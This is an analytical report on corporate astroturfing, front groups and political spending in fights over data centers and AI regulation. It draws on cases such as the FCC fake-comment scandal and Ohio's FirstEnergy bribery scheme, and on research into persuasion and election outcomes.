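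Comments sent online are much cheaper than a crowd. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking sites or charging more for faster access to them. It received more than 22 million comments, of which nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported. Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them:

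$4,200,000 ÷ 8,500,000 ≈ $0.49 per comment

The money went to lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details. According to the attorney general's report, quoted by Law&Crime, websites were supposed to offer visitors a reward, such as a discounted children's movie, in return for their name and address. Beside the offer, visitors would see a request to join the campaign against net neutrality, and if they agreed, a comment would go to the FCC in their name. Instead, the firms copied names they already had without asking, and one used details from a data breach. One comment carried the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

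There were also fake comments in favor of net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, apparently without a sponsor, and investigators never traced the source of another 1.6 million.

The FCC case suggests possible sources for some of the Project Jupiter comments. A careless lead generator might have produced the supportive form letters with out-of-state phone numbers, and a few people like the 19-year-old could have submitted the batches of mostly opposing comments. Both patterns also have innocent explanations. New York settled such questions in the FCC case by getting the firms' own records.

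### The firms in between

Few companies need crowds or thousands of letters often enough to keep staff for the work, so they hire specialists who serve many clients. The three lead generators that settled with New York in 2021 had worked on more than 100 other campaigns, helping produce over 1 million comments to federal agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, and 3.5 million signatures on letters and petitions to federal and state officials. Hawthorn, Entergy's contractor, received $3 million in 2016 from the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' national trade group, according to Utility Dive. Targeted Victory and Urban Legend seem to play a similar role in the AI fights.

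Unconnected campaigns can look coordinated because they use the same vendors. A shared vendor is therefore a good lead for a reporter but weak evidence of a common plan.

Intermediaries also give the client a way to deny knowledge. Entergy said Hawthorn had brought in Crowds on Demand without its knowledge. The council's investigators answered that executives "knew or should have known", since they had heard allegations of paid speakers as early as October 23, 2017, and had simply accepted Hawthorn's denial. Rice's texts show him buying attendance but don't mention paying the attendees.

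New York applied a more lenient test. Its attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge" of the fraud and concluded that they had not broken state law, but criticized them for ignoring warning signs and hiding their role. The lead generators paid instead, with three firms paying $4.4 million in 2021 and three more paying $615,000 in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

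Leading the Future has made the same type of denial about the news site Acutus, saying a vendor used it without the group's knowledge. That may well be true. A client would be in a better position to make this denial if it had asked the vendor in writing about the vendor's plans, and the case of Entergy's executives shows the risk of taking the vendor's word. New Orleans could hold Entergy to the stricter standard because the council regulates the utility. A county probably has much less leverage over a data center developer once it has rezoned the land.

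### The bribe inside a nonprofit

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility company, used 501(c)(4)s to pay for a law. Its power-generation business was losing money, and it wanted the state to subsidize two nuclear plants. In the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), FirstEnergy admitted that it and its generation affiliate had paid more than $59 million to a 501(c)(4) called Generation Now, knowing that a state legislator controlled it. The legislator, Larry Householder, became speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019 and pushed House Bill 6 through. The bill contained the nuclear bailout, worth about $1 billion, and tied the revenue of FirstEnergy's utilities to its level in 2018, a year of high electricity sales.

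About $15 million of the money first passed through another 501(c)(4), Partners for Progress. It looked independent, but FirstEnergy was its only funder and FirstEnergy executives helped choose its three directors, two of whom were company lobbyists. The group was incorporated in Delaware because the law there made it harder for outsiders to learn about it. FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became the state's top utility regulator.

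The company had to publish a statement that the scheme "would not have been possible" at that scale without a 501(c)(4). It also had to list its payments to such groups on its website for the three years of the agreement. None of the state lobbying laws described earlier would require that much of Amazon or OpenAI. Prosecutors say some of the money paid for a $38 million campaign to keep a repeal referendum off the ballot, according to ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*.

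Householder was serving a 20-year sentence as of June 2026, when ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reported new charges against two former executives. Their first trial had ended in March without a verdict. The jury was divided partly over whether Randazzo already counted as a public official when he received the money.

The AI campaigns use some of the same structures. Build American AI and Virginia Connects are 501(c)(4)s, and Leading the Future has routed money through new Delaware corporations, though a large share of American companies incorporate in Delaware for reasons unrelated to secrecy. But the crime in Ohio was the exchange of money for official acts, and no public evidence suggests such an exchange in the data center or AI campaigns. The Ohio case does show that public filings are not enough to tell a lawful 501(c)(4)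 from a corrupt one. Before the arrests, someone looking up Generation Now would have found a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, like hundreds of others.

### Hidden money among the neighbors

Knox County, Ohio, is the best precedent for what data center supporters allege about their opponents. In November 2023, a new group called Knox Smart Development invited residents to a "town hall" in a thousand-seat theater, with free food and alcohol, to hear the case against the Frasier solar farm. CJR's *Fossil fuel interests are working to kill solar in one Ohio county*, a joint investigation with ProPublica and the climate newsroom Floodlight, found that the group had a single member, Jared Yost. The group's larger funders included Tom Rastin, a retired executive of Ariel Corporation, which makes natural gas compressors and is the county's biggest employer.

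Rastin also leads the Empowerment Alliance, a gas advocacy group that has spent at least $6.3 million since 2020 on a public education campaign. The campaign included a column in the Mount Vernon News, the county's only newspaper, whose new owner belongs to a large network of pay-for-play local news sites. In one year the paper ran at least 42 online stories about Frasier, half of which mentioned Knox Smart Development. A county commissioner who thought landowners should be free to lease to solar companies lost his primary.

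Yost says that Rastin never tried to steer the group and that the oil and gas industry is not involved. Rastin is a local resident and can fund any cause he likes. But the group called itself a simple grassroots defender of the county and left residents to find out about him from others. The evidence doesn't quite show that Rastin set up or ran the group, which would make it a front group.

Many of the opponents were genuine. Preserve Knox County, a separate group, included people whose land borders the site, and they worried about farmland and sandhill cranes. Dismissing them because of Rastin's donations would have been as wrong as taking Knox Smart Development at its word.

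No comparable evidence has turned up against a local group that opposes data centers. A commercial motive is also harder to find. A gas executive had a commercial reason to stop solar panels, but gas producers, utilities and builders all gain from new data centers. The known funders of the opposition are mostly foundations with environmental or political aims. A rival developer could have a reason to block a particular site, so that possibility is worth checking.

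Rastin's role came out under oath in August 2024, at a state power siting board hearing on Frasier, when the developer's lawyers asked Yost who his biggest donors were. The Mount Vernon News ran two stories on the hearing but left out that part of the testimony. Utility commissions question witnesses in much the same way, but a group that only buys ads doesn't have to send a witness.

### Where the comparison breaks down

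Jackson and Totoni argue that the tech industry is borrowing from earlier industries' playbooks. They are largely right about tactics, but the tobacco companies became notorious for denying harms they knew about, and the analogy fails there. A federal court found a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public" and barred the companies from recreating bodies like the Tobacco Institute, according to *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*.

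Nothing on record about data centers resembles that. Their effects on bills, water and jobs vary by place, and public bodies can measure them, as Virginia's auditors did. The industry's secrecy about individual sites is a problem, but a much less serious one than concealing that a product kills its users. The analogy is even weaker for AI rules, because the leading developers publish accounts of their models' dangers, and one of them pays for a campaign in favor of regulation.

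The evidence also differs. Historians can reconstruct what Philip Morris intended because the 1998 settlement between the states and the tobacco companies forced the release of internal documents, as *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* explains. FirstEnergy's emails became public through a criminal case. Entergy at first cleared its own employees, then gave the council hundreds of documents, and handed over about 1,200 more only when investigators pressed. The investigators said Entergy was still withholding text messages when they finished.

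For most AI and data center campaigns, reporters have registration forms, ad libraries and tax returns, and sometimes a leaked email or an accidental disclosure. In the Knox County case, reporters know that Rastin's wife, Karen Buchwald Wright, gave $700,000 in 2019 to the State Policy Network, which now promotes the right to compute. They know this because a government site mistakenly posted a tax record showing the donor's name, which would normally have been hidden.

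The lack of paid crowds or bribes in the data center record is less reassuring than it sounds, because in early 2018 the record on Entergy showed none either, apart from some rumors about people in orange shirts. But the older cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because something in them was bad enough to prompt a lawsuit or an inquiry, which produced the documents. Plenty of trade associations ran locally branded ads in the 1990s without being subpoenaed, and most of those campaigns were presumably no worse than Oregon Connects.

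## Do these campaigns change opinions, votes or laws?

The evidence on these campaigns' effects is fairly good for opinions, thinner for votes and weakest for laws. Researchers can test how a message affects opinions by choosing at random who reads it, but they can't rerun an election or a legislative session without the advertising. Entergy and the broadband companies got the decisions they wanted, but they might have got them without paid crowds or invented comments. The same doubt applies to campaigns for data centers and against AI rules.

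### What an op-ed does to its readers

Op-eds persuade people who read them. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five published op-eds that argued for libertarian positions such as a flat tax. They recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each person to read one op-ed or none. The op-eds included the newspaper's masthead and the line about the author, as they would for ordinary readers. All participants answered the same questions afterward. The researchers repeated the experiment with four of the op-eds on 2,181 people who work in or around politics, including journalists, lobbyists and legislative staff.

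The op-eds moved the Mechanical Turk group toward the author's view by between 0.43 points (a piece on climate change) and 0.92 points (a defense of Wall Street) on a seven-point scale. In that group, about 70 percent of readers agreed with the author, compared with 50 percent of people who had read nothing. The gain among the political professionals was about 12 percentage points. Democrats also moved toward the libertarian arguments, though less than Republicans did. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and in the Mechanical Turk group it had barely shrunk further after thirty.

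The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the Mechanical Turk participants and employed two of the three researchers, and its scholars wrote four of the op-eds. These ties are a reason to check the work, which holds up well. The researchers registered most of their analysis in advance, though not the agreement measure, and Cato let them publish whatever they found. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* corrects ten mistakes in the article, and none of the corrections changes a conclusion.

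The researchers also estimated what this kind of persuasion costs:

cost per mind changed = cost of the op-ed ÷ (readers × share of readers who change their minds)

A $5,000 column that reaches 400,000 people and persuades 20 percent of them costs about 6 cents per person persuaded, while a $50,000 column that reaches 200,000 and persuades 10 percent costs $2.50. Even a very successful op-ed reaches only about 0.2 percent of American adults, so persuading a tenth of its readers would move national opinion by 0.02 percentage points. The experiment probably overstates the effect, since newspaper readers can skip a column or read a reply beside it.

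If half of a local paper's readers look at the opinion page and a quarter of those read a given column, as the researchers assumed for USA Today, a column in a paper with a circulation of 2,400, like L'Observateur in Louisiana, would reach 300 readers. Between 30 and 60 of them would change their minds, at $83 to $167 each. That is an expensive way to move public opinion, but it may be a cheap way to reach a county commissioner. The political professionals in the experiment were harder to persuade than other people, but a county board has only a few members to persuade.

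### Does the sponsor's name matter?

Third-party advocacy rests on the idea that an argument works better when it comes from someone other than the company. Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues (2026), in *Can interest groups shape public opinion?*, tested a related idea on 9,000 people in Germany and the United Kingdom. They showed people messages in favor of electric-car subsidies or a carbon tax. Each message came from Greenpeace, a broad coalition or no named group. The messages raised support for the subsidies, at least briefly, but the sender made no significant difference. None raised support for the carbon tax, which would have cost people money.

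To people living next to a data center, it probably feels more like the tax than the subsidy, which may be why the America Connects ads focus so much on companies paying their own costs.

The experiment did not include a company as the sender, and a company's name could easily make an argument less persuasive. Drapeau (2026), in *The data-center backlash has broken into the midterms*, describes a survey of 1,566 voters that his own firm helped run. When asked which company they would trust to operate a data center responsibly, three in four chose none or were unsure. A name like Oregon Connects may therefore help mainly by keeping Amazon's and Meta's names out of the ad, whether or not it sounds local.

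Hartmann and colleagues also found tentative signs that the messages worked by leading people to believe that more of the public supported the policy. Astroturfing tries to create that impression directly, so it could influence people who pay no attention to the arguments.

The closest test of a hidden sponsor is an older, smaller experiment, *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007). It used three real groups with misleading names, including the National Wetlands Coalition, which opposed federal limits on developing wetlands and had ExxonMobil among its sponsors. The participants were 204 students at three Midwestern universities, all of whom initially favored the government action that their assigned group opposed. In the second week, some read a general warning about front groups and the rest read an unrelated editorial. A week later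 they all read a press release from one of the groups, and a week after that they read a news story revealing who funded it.

The press releases weakened the students' support for government action and improved their opinion of the front group. Their opinion of the corporate sponsor did not change, since the press releases did not mention it. After the news story, their improved opinion of the front group faded and they thought less of the sponsor. Students who had already read the warning were harder to persuade.

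Every student read the news story, so some of the persuasion might have worn off within the week even without it. Fading memory would not explain why the sponsor's reputation suffered, though. The bigger problem in applying the result is that few people who see an ad ever read the exposé. The America Connects ads surely had far more viewers than the articles about who was behind them had readers. A sponsor might reasonably accept the risk of a backlash among the small share of viewers who find out.

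### Opposition grew while the ads ran

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area in March 2026, with 48 percent strongly opposed. By comparison, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported that opposition to new local data centers rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in a June and July survey of 1,320 adults, while support fell from 21 to 14 percent.

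The two pollsters' figures are not comparable, so they don't show that opposition fell from 71 to 61 percent between March and July. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 25 percent did. Gallup (2026) offered only degrees of favoring and opposing, and its question mentioned AI. Later polls also found broad opposition. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) cites a Decision Desk poll, and NPR cites an Economist/YouGov poll in which about two-thirds were opposed.

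The Data Center Coalition's state groups were advertising during those same months, but the polls don't show whether the ads failed or were "backfiring," as Inside Climate News claimed in a headline. Nobody knows how much opposition there would have been without the ads, and it might have been higher.

A national poll could also easily miss a real effect. The eight states with America Connects groups have a little under 30 percent of the US population. If the ads had cut opposition there by 5 percentage points, the national figure would have been about 1.5 points lower, which is within Annenberg's 3.5-point margin of error.

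Comparing the states with each other would also be misleading. Six of the eight states where the coalition advertised are in the South or Midwest, where Gallup found opposition of 75 and 76 percent before most of the ads began, compared with 63 percent in the West. A poll of all the states today would probably find more opposition where the coalition advertised, but much of that difference would predate the ads.

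The increase seems to have come from something specific to data centers, because Annenberg found that views of AI in general had barely changed. Frequent users of AI were more optimistic about the technology but just as opposed to a data center nearby. Actual proposals to build data centers are a likely cause. Jeremy Solomon, whose company Learnewable analyzes county records, told Inside Climate News that counties where past projects had gone well still scored worse than counties that had never had one. If he is right, it will be hard to reassure other towns with success stories like Meta's ad about Altoona, Iowa.

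The ads address some of the public's worries. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned resource use, chiefly water and energy, and about one in five mentioned economic harm, such as higher utility bills. Among supporters, 55 percent mentioned jobs. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, describes research on public opinion about data centers as limited but finds that acceptance often depends on local costs and benefits. That leaves some room to change minds, although the 44 percent who told Annenberg they were strongly opposed will be hard to persuade.

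### Data centers on the ballot

The side favoring tighter control won 46 of 47 local votes in 2026. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 41 of the 47 were held on November 3, and that this side won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. The one loss that day was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement for large developments.

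Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that over half of the measures were in Ohio. In an October poll there, 71 percent favored a temporary ban on new construction, so the local results do not look like a fluke. But they come from a biased sample of places, because residents are more likely to petition for a vote where a project has already angered them. Even a measure worded in favor of a data center can start with its opponents, who may force a referendum on something the council has approved.

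These votes are also a weak test of the industry's ability to persuade, because it may not have tried very hard. Bisnow's *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil* reported in June that local contests had not yet drawn money on the scale of federal races. Sam Bernhardt of Food & Water Watch, an opponent of the industry, told Bisnow that a company trying to decide a local election would face "a lot of blowback". A cautious company could share that view.

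The ban that Monterey Park voters passed in June stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). According to Ballotpedia's *Local ballot measure elections in 2026* (2026), voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, the site of a planned OpenAI data center, decided by 2,710 to 1,371 that the city must ask them before creating a special tax district worth more than $10 million. Cities commonly use these districts to pay for the roads and pipes a large project needs.

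### What the super PACs bought

The AI industry spent its political money mostly on candidates, and much of it on ones who lost. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The most they spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, which came from two groups linked to Leading the Future and supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

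White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combined AI and cryptocurrency money and found that the two industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The industries spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Most of the losing money went to one race, in which crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from winning an Ohio Senate seat. He won. In the other eleven races, the industries spent less than $11 million on losing sides, so more of their money went to winners.

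The election also went very well for Democrats, who had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by November 5. Most of the AI-backed candidates who lost close races were Republicans, and many would have lost whoever funded them. For the same reason, two results involving a group that favors regulation aren't much evidence about AI. Public First's network spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in an Alabama primary, who then lost in November, and $600,000 opposing a Republican in Colorado, who also lost.

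The most expensive AI fight took place in June, before the Democratic wave. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the author of a law it disliked, but it did not get a more sympathetic member of Congress, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

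The most valuable effect of this spending may be fear among legislators, which election results can miss. A legislator who watched $8 million go into attacks on Bores might quietly drop a bill. White argues that the crypto groups' leverage in Congress depends on this fear, and that Brown's victory has weakened it. The AI groups may have a similar problem. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported in late October that they were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Also in October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

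The effect on state races is harder to judge. Forge the Future, the committee Meta set up to help Texas Republicans, spent $1.3 million in the state's primaries, according to Bisnow. It may have helped some of its candidates win nominations. But Democrats won the majority in the Texas House in November, so any of those Republicans who won House seats will have less power over AI bills than Meta presumably hoped.

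### Wins and losses in the states

State decisions are where the industry's record is most mixed, and nearly every result has more than one plausible explanation.

| Decision | Result for the industry | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia bill to halt data center tax incentives | Win: the governor vetoed it | Governors want to attract investment |
| Ohio budget provision limiting new tax exemptions, 2025 | Win: the governor vetoed it | The same, and construction jobs |
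| Ohio large-load tariff, 2025 | Loss | The utility wanted it too |
| Maine moratorium, 2026 | Win: the governor vetoed it | The bill did not exempt one popular project |
| Oregon pause on a property tax break, 2026 | Loss | Newspaper reporting on who benefited |
| North Carolina repeal of the electricity tax exemption, 2026 | Partial loss | Anger over power bills; the state gains revenue |
| New York pause on permits, 2026 | Loss | Election year; legislators wanted their own moratorium |
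| Texas halt on new grid connections, 2026 | Loss, perhaps temporary | More requests than the grid could handle |
| Several hundred local bans and moratoriums | Mostly losses | Residents' objections to particular projects |

Hendrix reported that the Data Center Coalition lobbied for the outcome it got in both Georgia and Ohio. But both governors may have needed little persuading, because a new data center gives a governor an investment to announce and construction unions often want the work. The Ohio veto also helped the coalition's biggest members less than it helped developers that had yet to sign an agreement. Zach Schiller of Policy Matters Ohio, a research institute, told Hendrix that companies such as Amazon already had exemptions that would last for decades. The benefit to the other developers may not have lasted, because by August 2026 McGuireWoods was listing Ohio among the states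 that had frozen their incentives.

The coalition, Amazon and Google opposed the Ohio tariff and lost. Their opponents were unusually strong, because the utility, AEP Ohio, and consumer groups both supported the tariff. The outcome suggests that the industry has more trouble when another large company has something to lose. Drapeau reports, from the utility's figures, that developers originally asked for more than 30,000 megawatts but signed contracts for 5,642 under the new terms, on top of 12,219 contracted earlier. Many of the original requests were probably speculative, which gave regulators a good reason, apart from any lobbying, to ask for money up front.

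In Oregon, a newspaper seems to have mattered more than any advocacy group. Governor Tina Kotek's bill would originally have expanded two tax break programs, but she backed down after The Oregonian reported that most of the benefits were going to data centers, according to Baumhardt. The legislature then paused the smallest of the state's three main industrial tax breaks for a year. Data center supporters could see this as a defeat, or as a success because they kept the other two.

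North Carolina offers a more direct comparison with advertising because the coalition's ads were running there when the legislature repealed the tax exemption for electricity. When Governor Josh Stein signed the repeal, he said that "you and I will no longer be subsidizing their energy consumption", implying that the ads' main promise had been untrue. Lawmakers kept the tax exemption for equipment, perhaps because of the coalition's lobbying or as an ordinary compromise. Ten counties, 17 cities and the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians also adopted moratoriums, while two local governments rejected them.

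New York Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for re-election, ordered a pause on permits when the legislature was about to approve its own one-year moratorium. The order let her respond to the public's anger on her own terms. In Pennsylvania, where Pennsylvania Connects had been advertising on television, Governor Josh Shapiro required local approval for AI data centers and removed them from a program that speeds up permits. The ads may have softened the new conditions, but there is no sign that they prevented them.

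The record on AI rules is also mixed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 and a weakened RAISE Act became law.

The industry won mostly when one official could decide, and lost mostly when many people were watching. The theory that organized interests do best on issues the public ignores would explain this pattern, but Hartmann and colleagues note that studies of the theory disagree. Timing is a simpler explanation. The Georgia and Ohio vetoes came before the public turned sharply against data centers, and most of the losses came afterward. Maine's veto fits neither explanation, since it came in 2026 and concerned a widely discussed bill.

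### Why spending and results do not line up

Organizations spend money where they expect a fight, so it is very hard to tell from a list of wins and losses whether the spending worked.

Suppose the coalition advertises only in states where it would otherwise lose 60 percent of the time, and the ads reduce that to 50 percent. In quiet states, where it does not advertise, it loses 20 percent of the time. Someone who compared the two groups of states would find that the industry loses far more often where it advertises:

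observed gap = effect of the ads + gap that would have existed anyway

30 points = −10 points + 40 points

The ads helped, and the comparison makes them look harmful. Inside Climate News' "backfiring" headline could be a mistake of this kind.

Super PACs can also look more effective than they are because they often give to candidates who are already certain to win, which may earn them some gratitude. White found that 82 percent of the candidates endorsed in 2024 by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, had at least a 75 percent chance of winning. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the 2026 general election, mostly in safe seats, so a high win rate in those races would be very weak evidence that its money changed the results.

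Experiments avoid the problem by assigning messages at random, but effects measured in surveys are often smaller elsewhere. Hartmann and colleagues describe a German study in which messages about a trade agreement had larger effects in a survey than in letters. In another study, repeated television ads slightly increased support for protecting transgender people from discrimination, while similar ads about immigration did not work. Coppock and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned Virginia residents to receive the Washington Post or the Washington Times. It found little change in political knowledge or opinions, though recipients of either paper became more likely to support the Democratic candidate for governor.

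Because researchers cannot assign laws at random, some study what organizations do after they receive money. *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues, matched corporate foundation grants with public comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 through 2016. Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

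The timing makes this stronger evidence than an overlap between donors and allies. If companies merely gave to nonprofits that had always agreed with them, the comments should not cluster just after the grants. A company might still give when it knows a friendly nonprofit is about to comment, and the grant might pay for staff time without changing anyone's view. The finding about regulators is less certain, because an argument that many groups make may simply be a good one. Even so, a regulator who treated the nonprofit as independent would have given the company's position extra weight.
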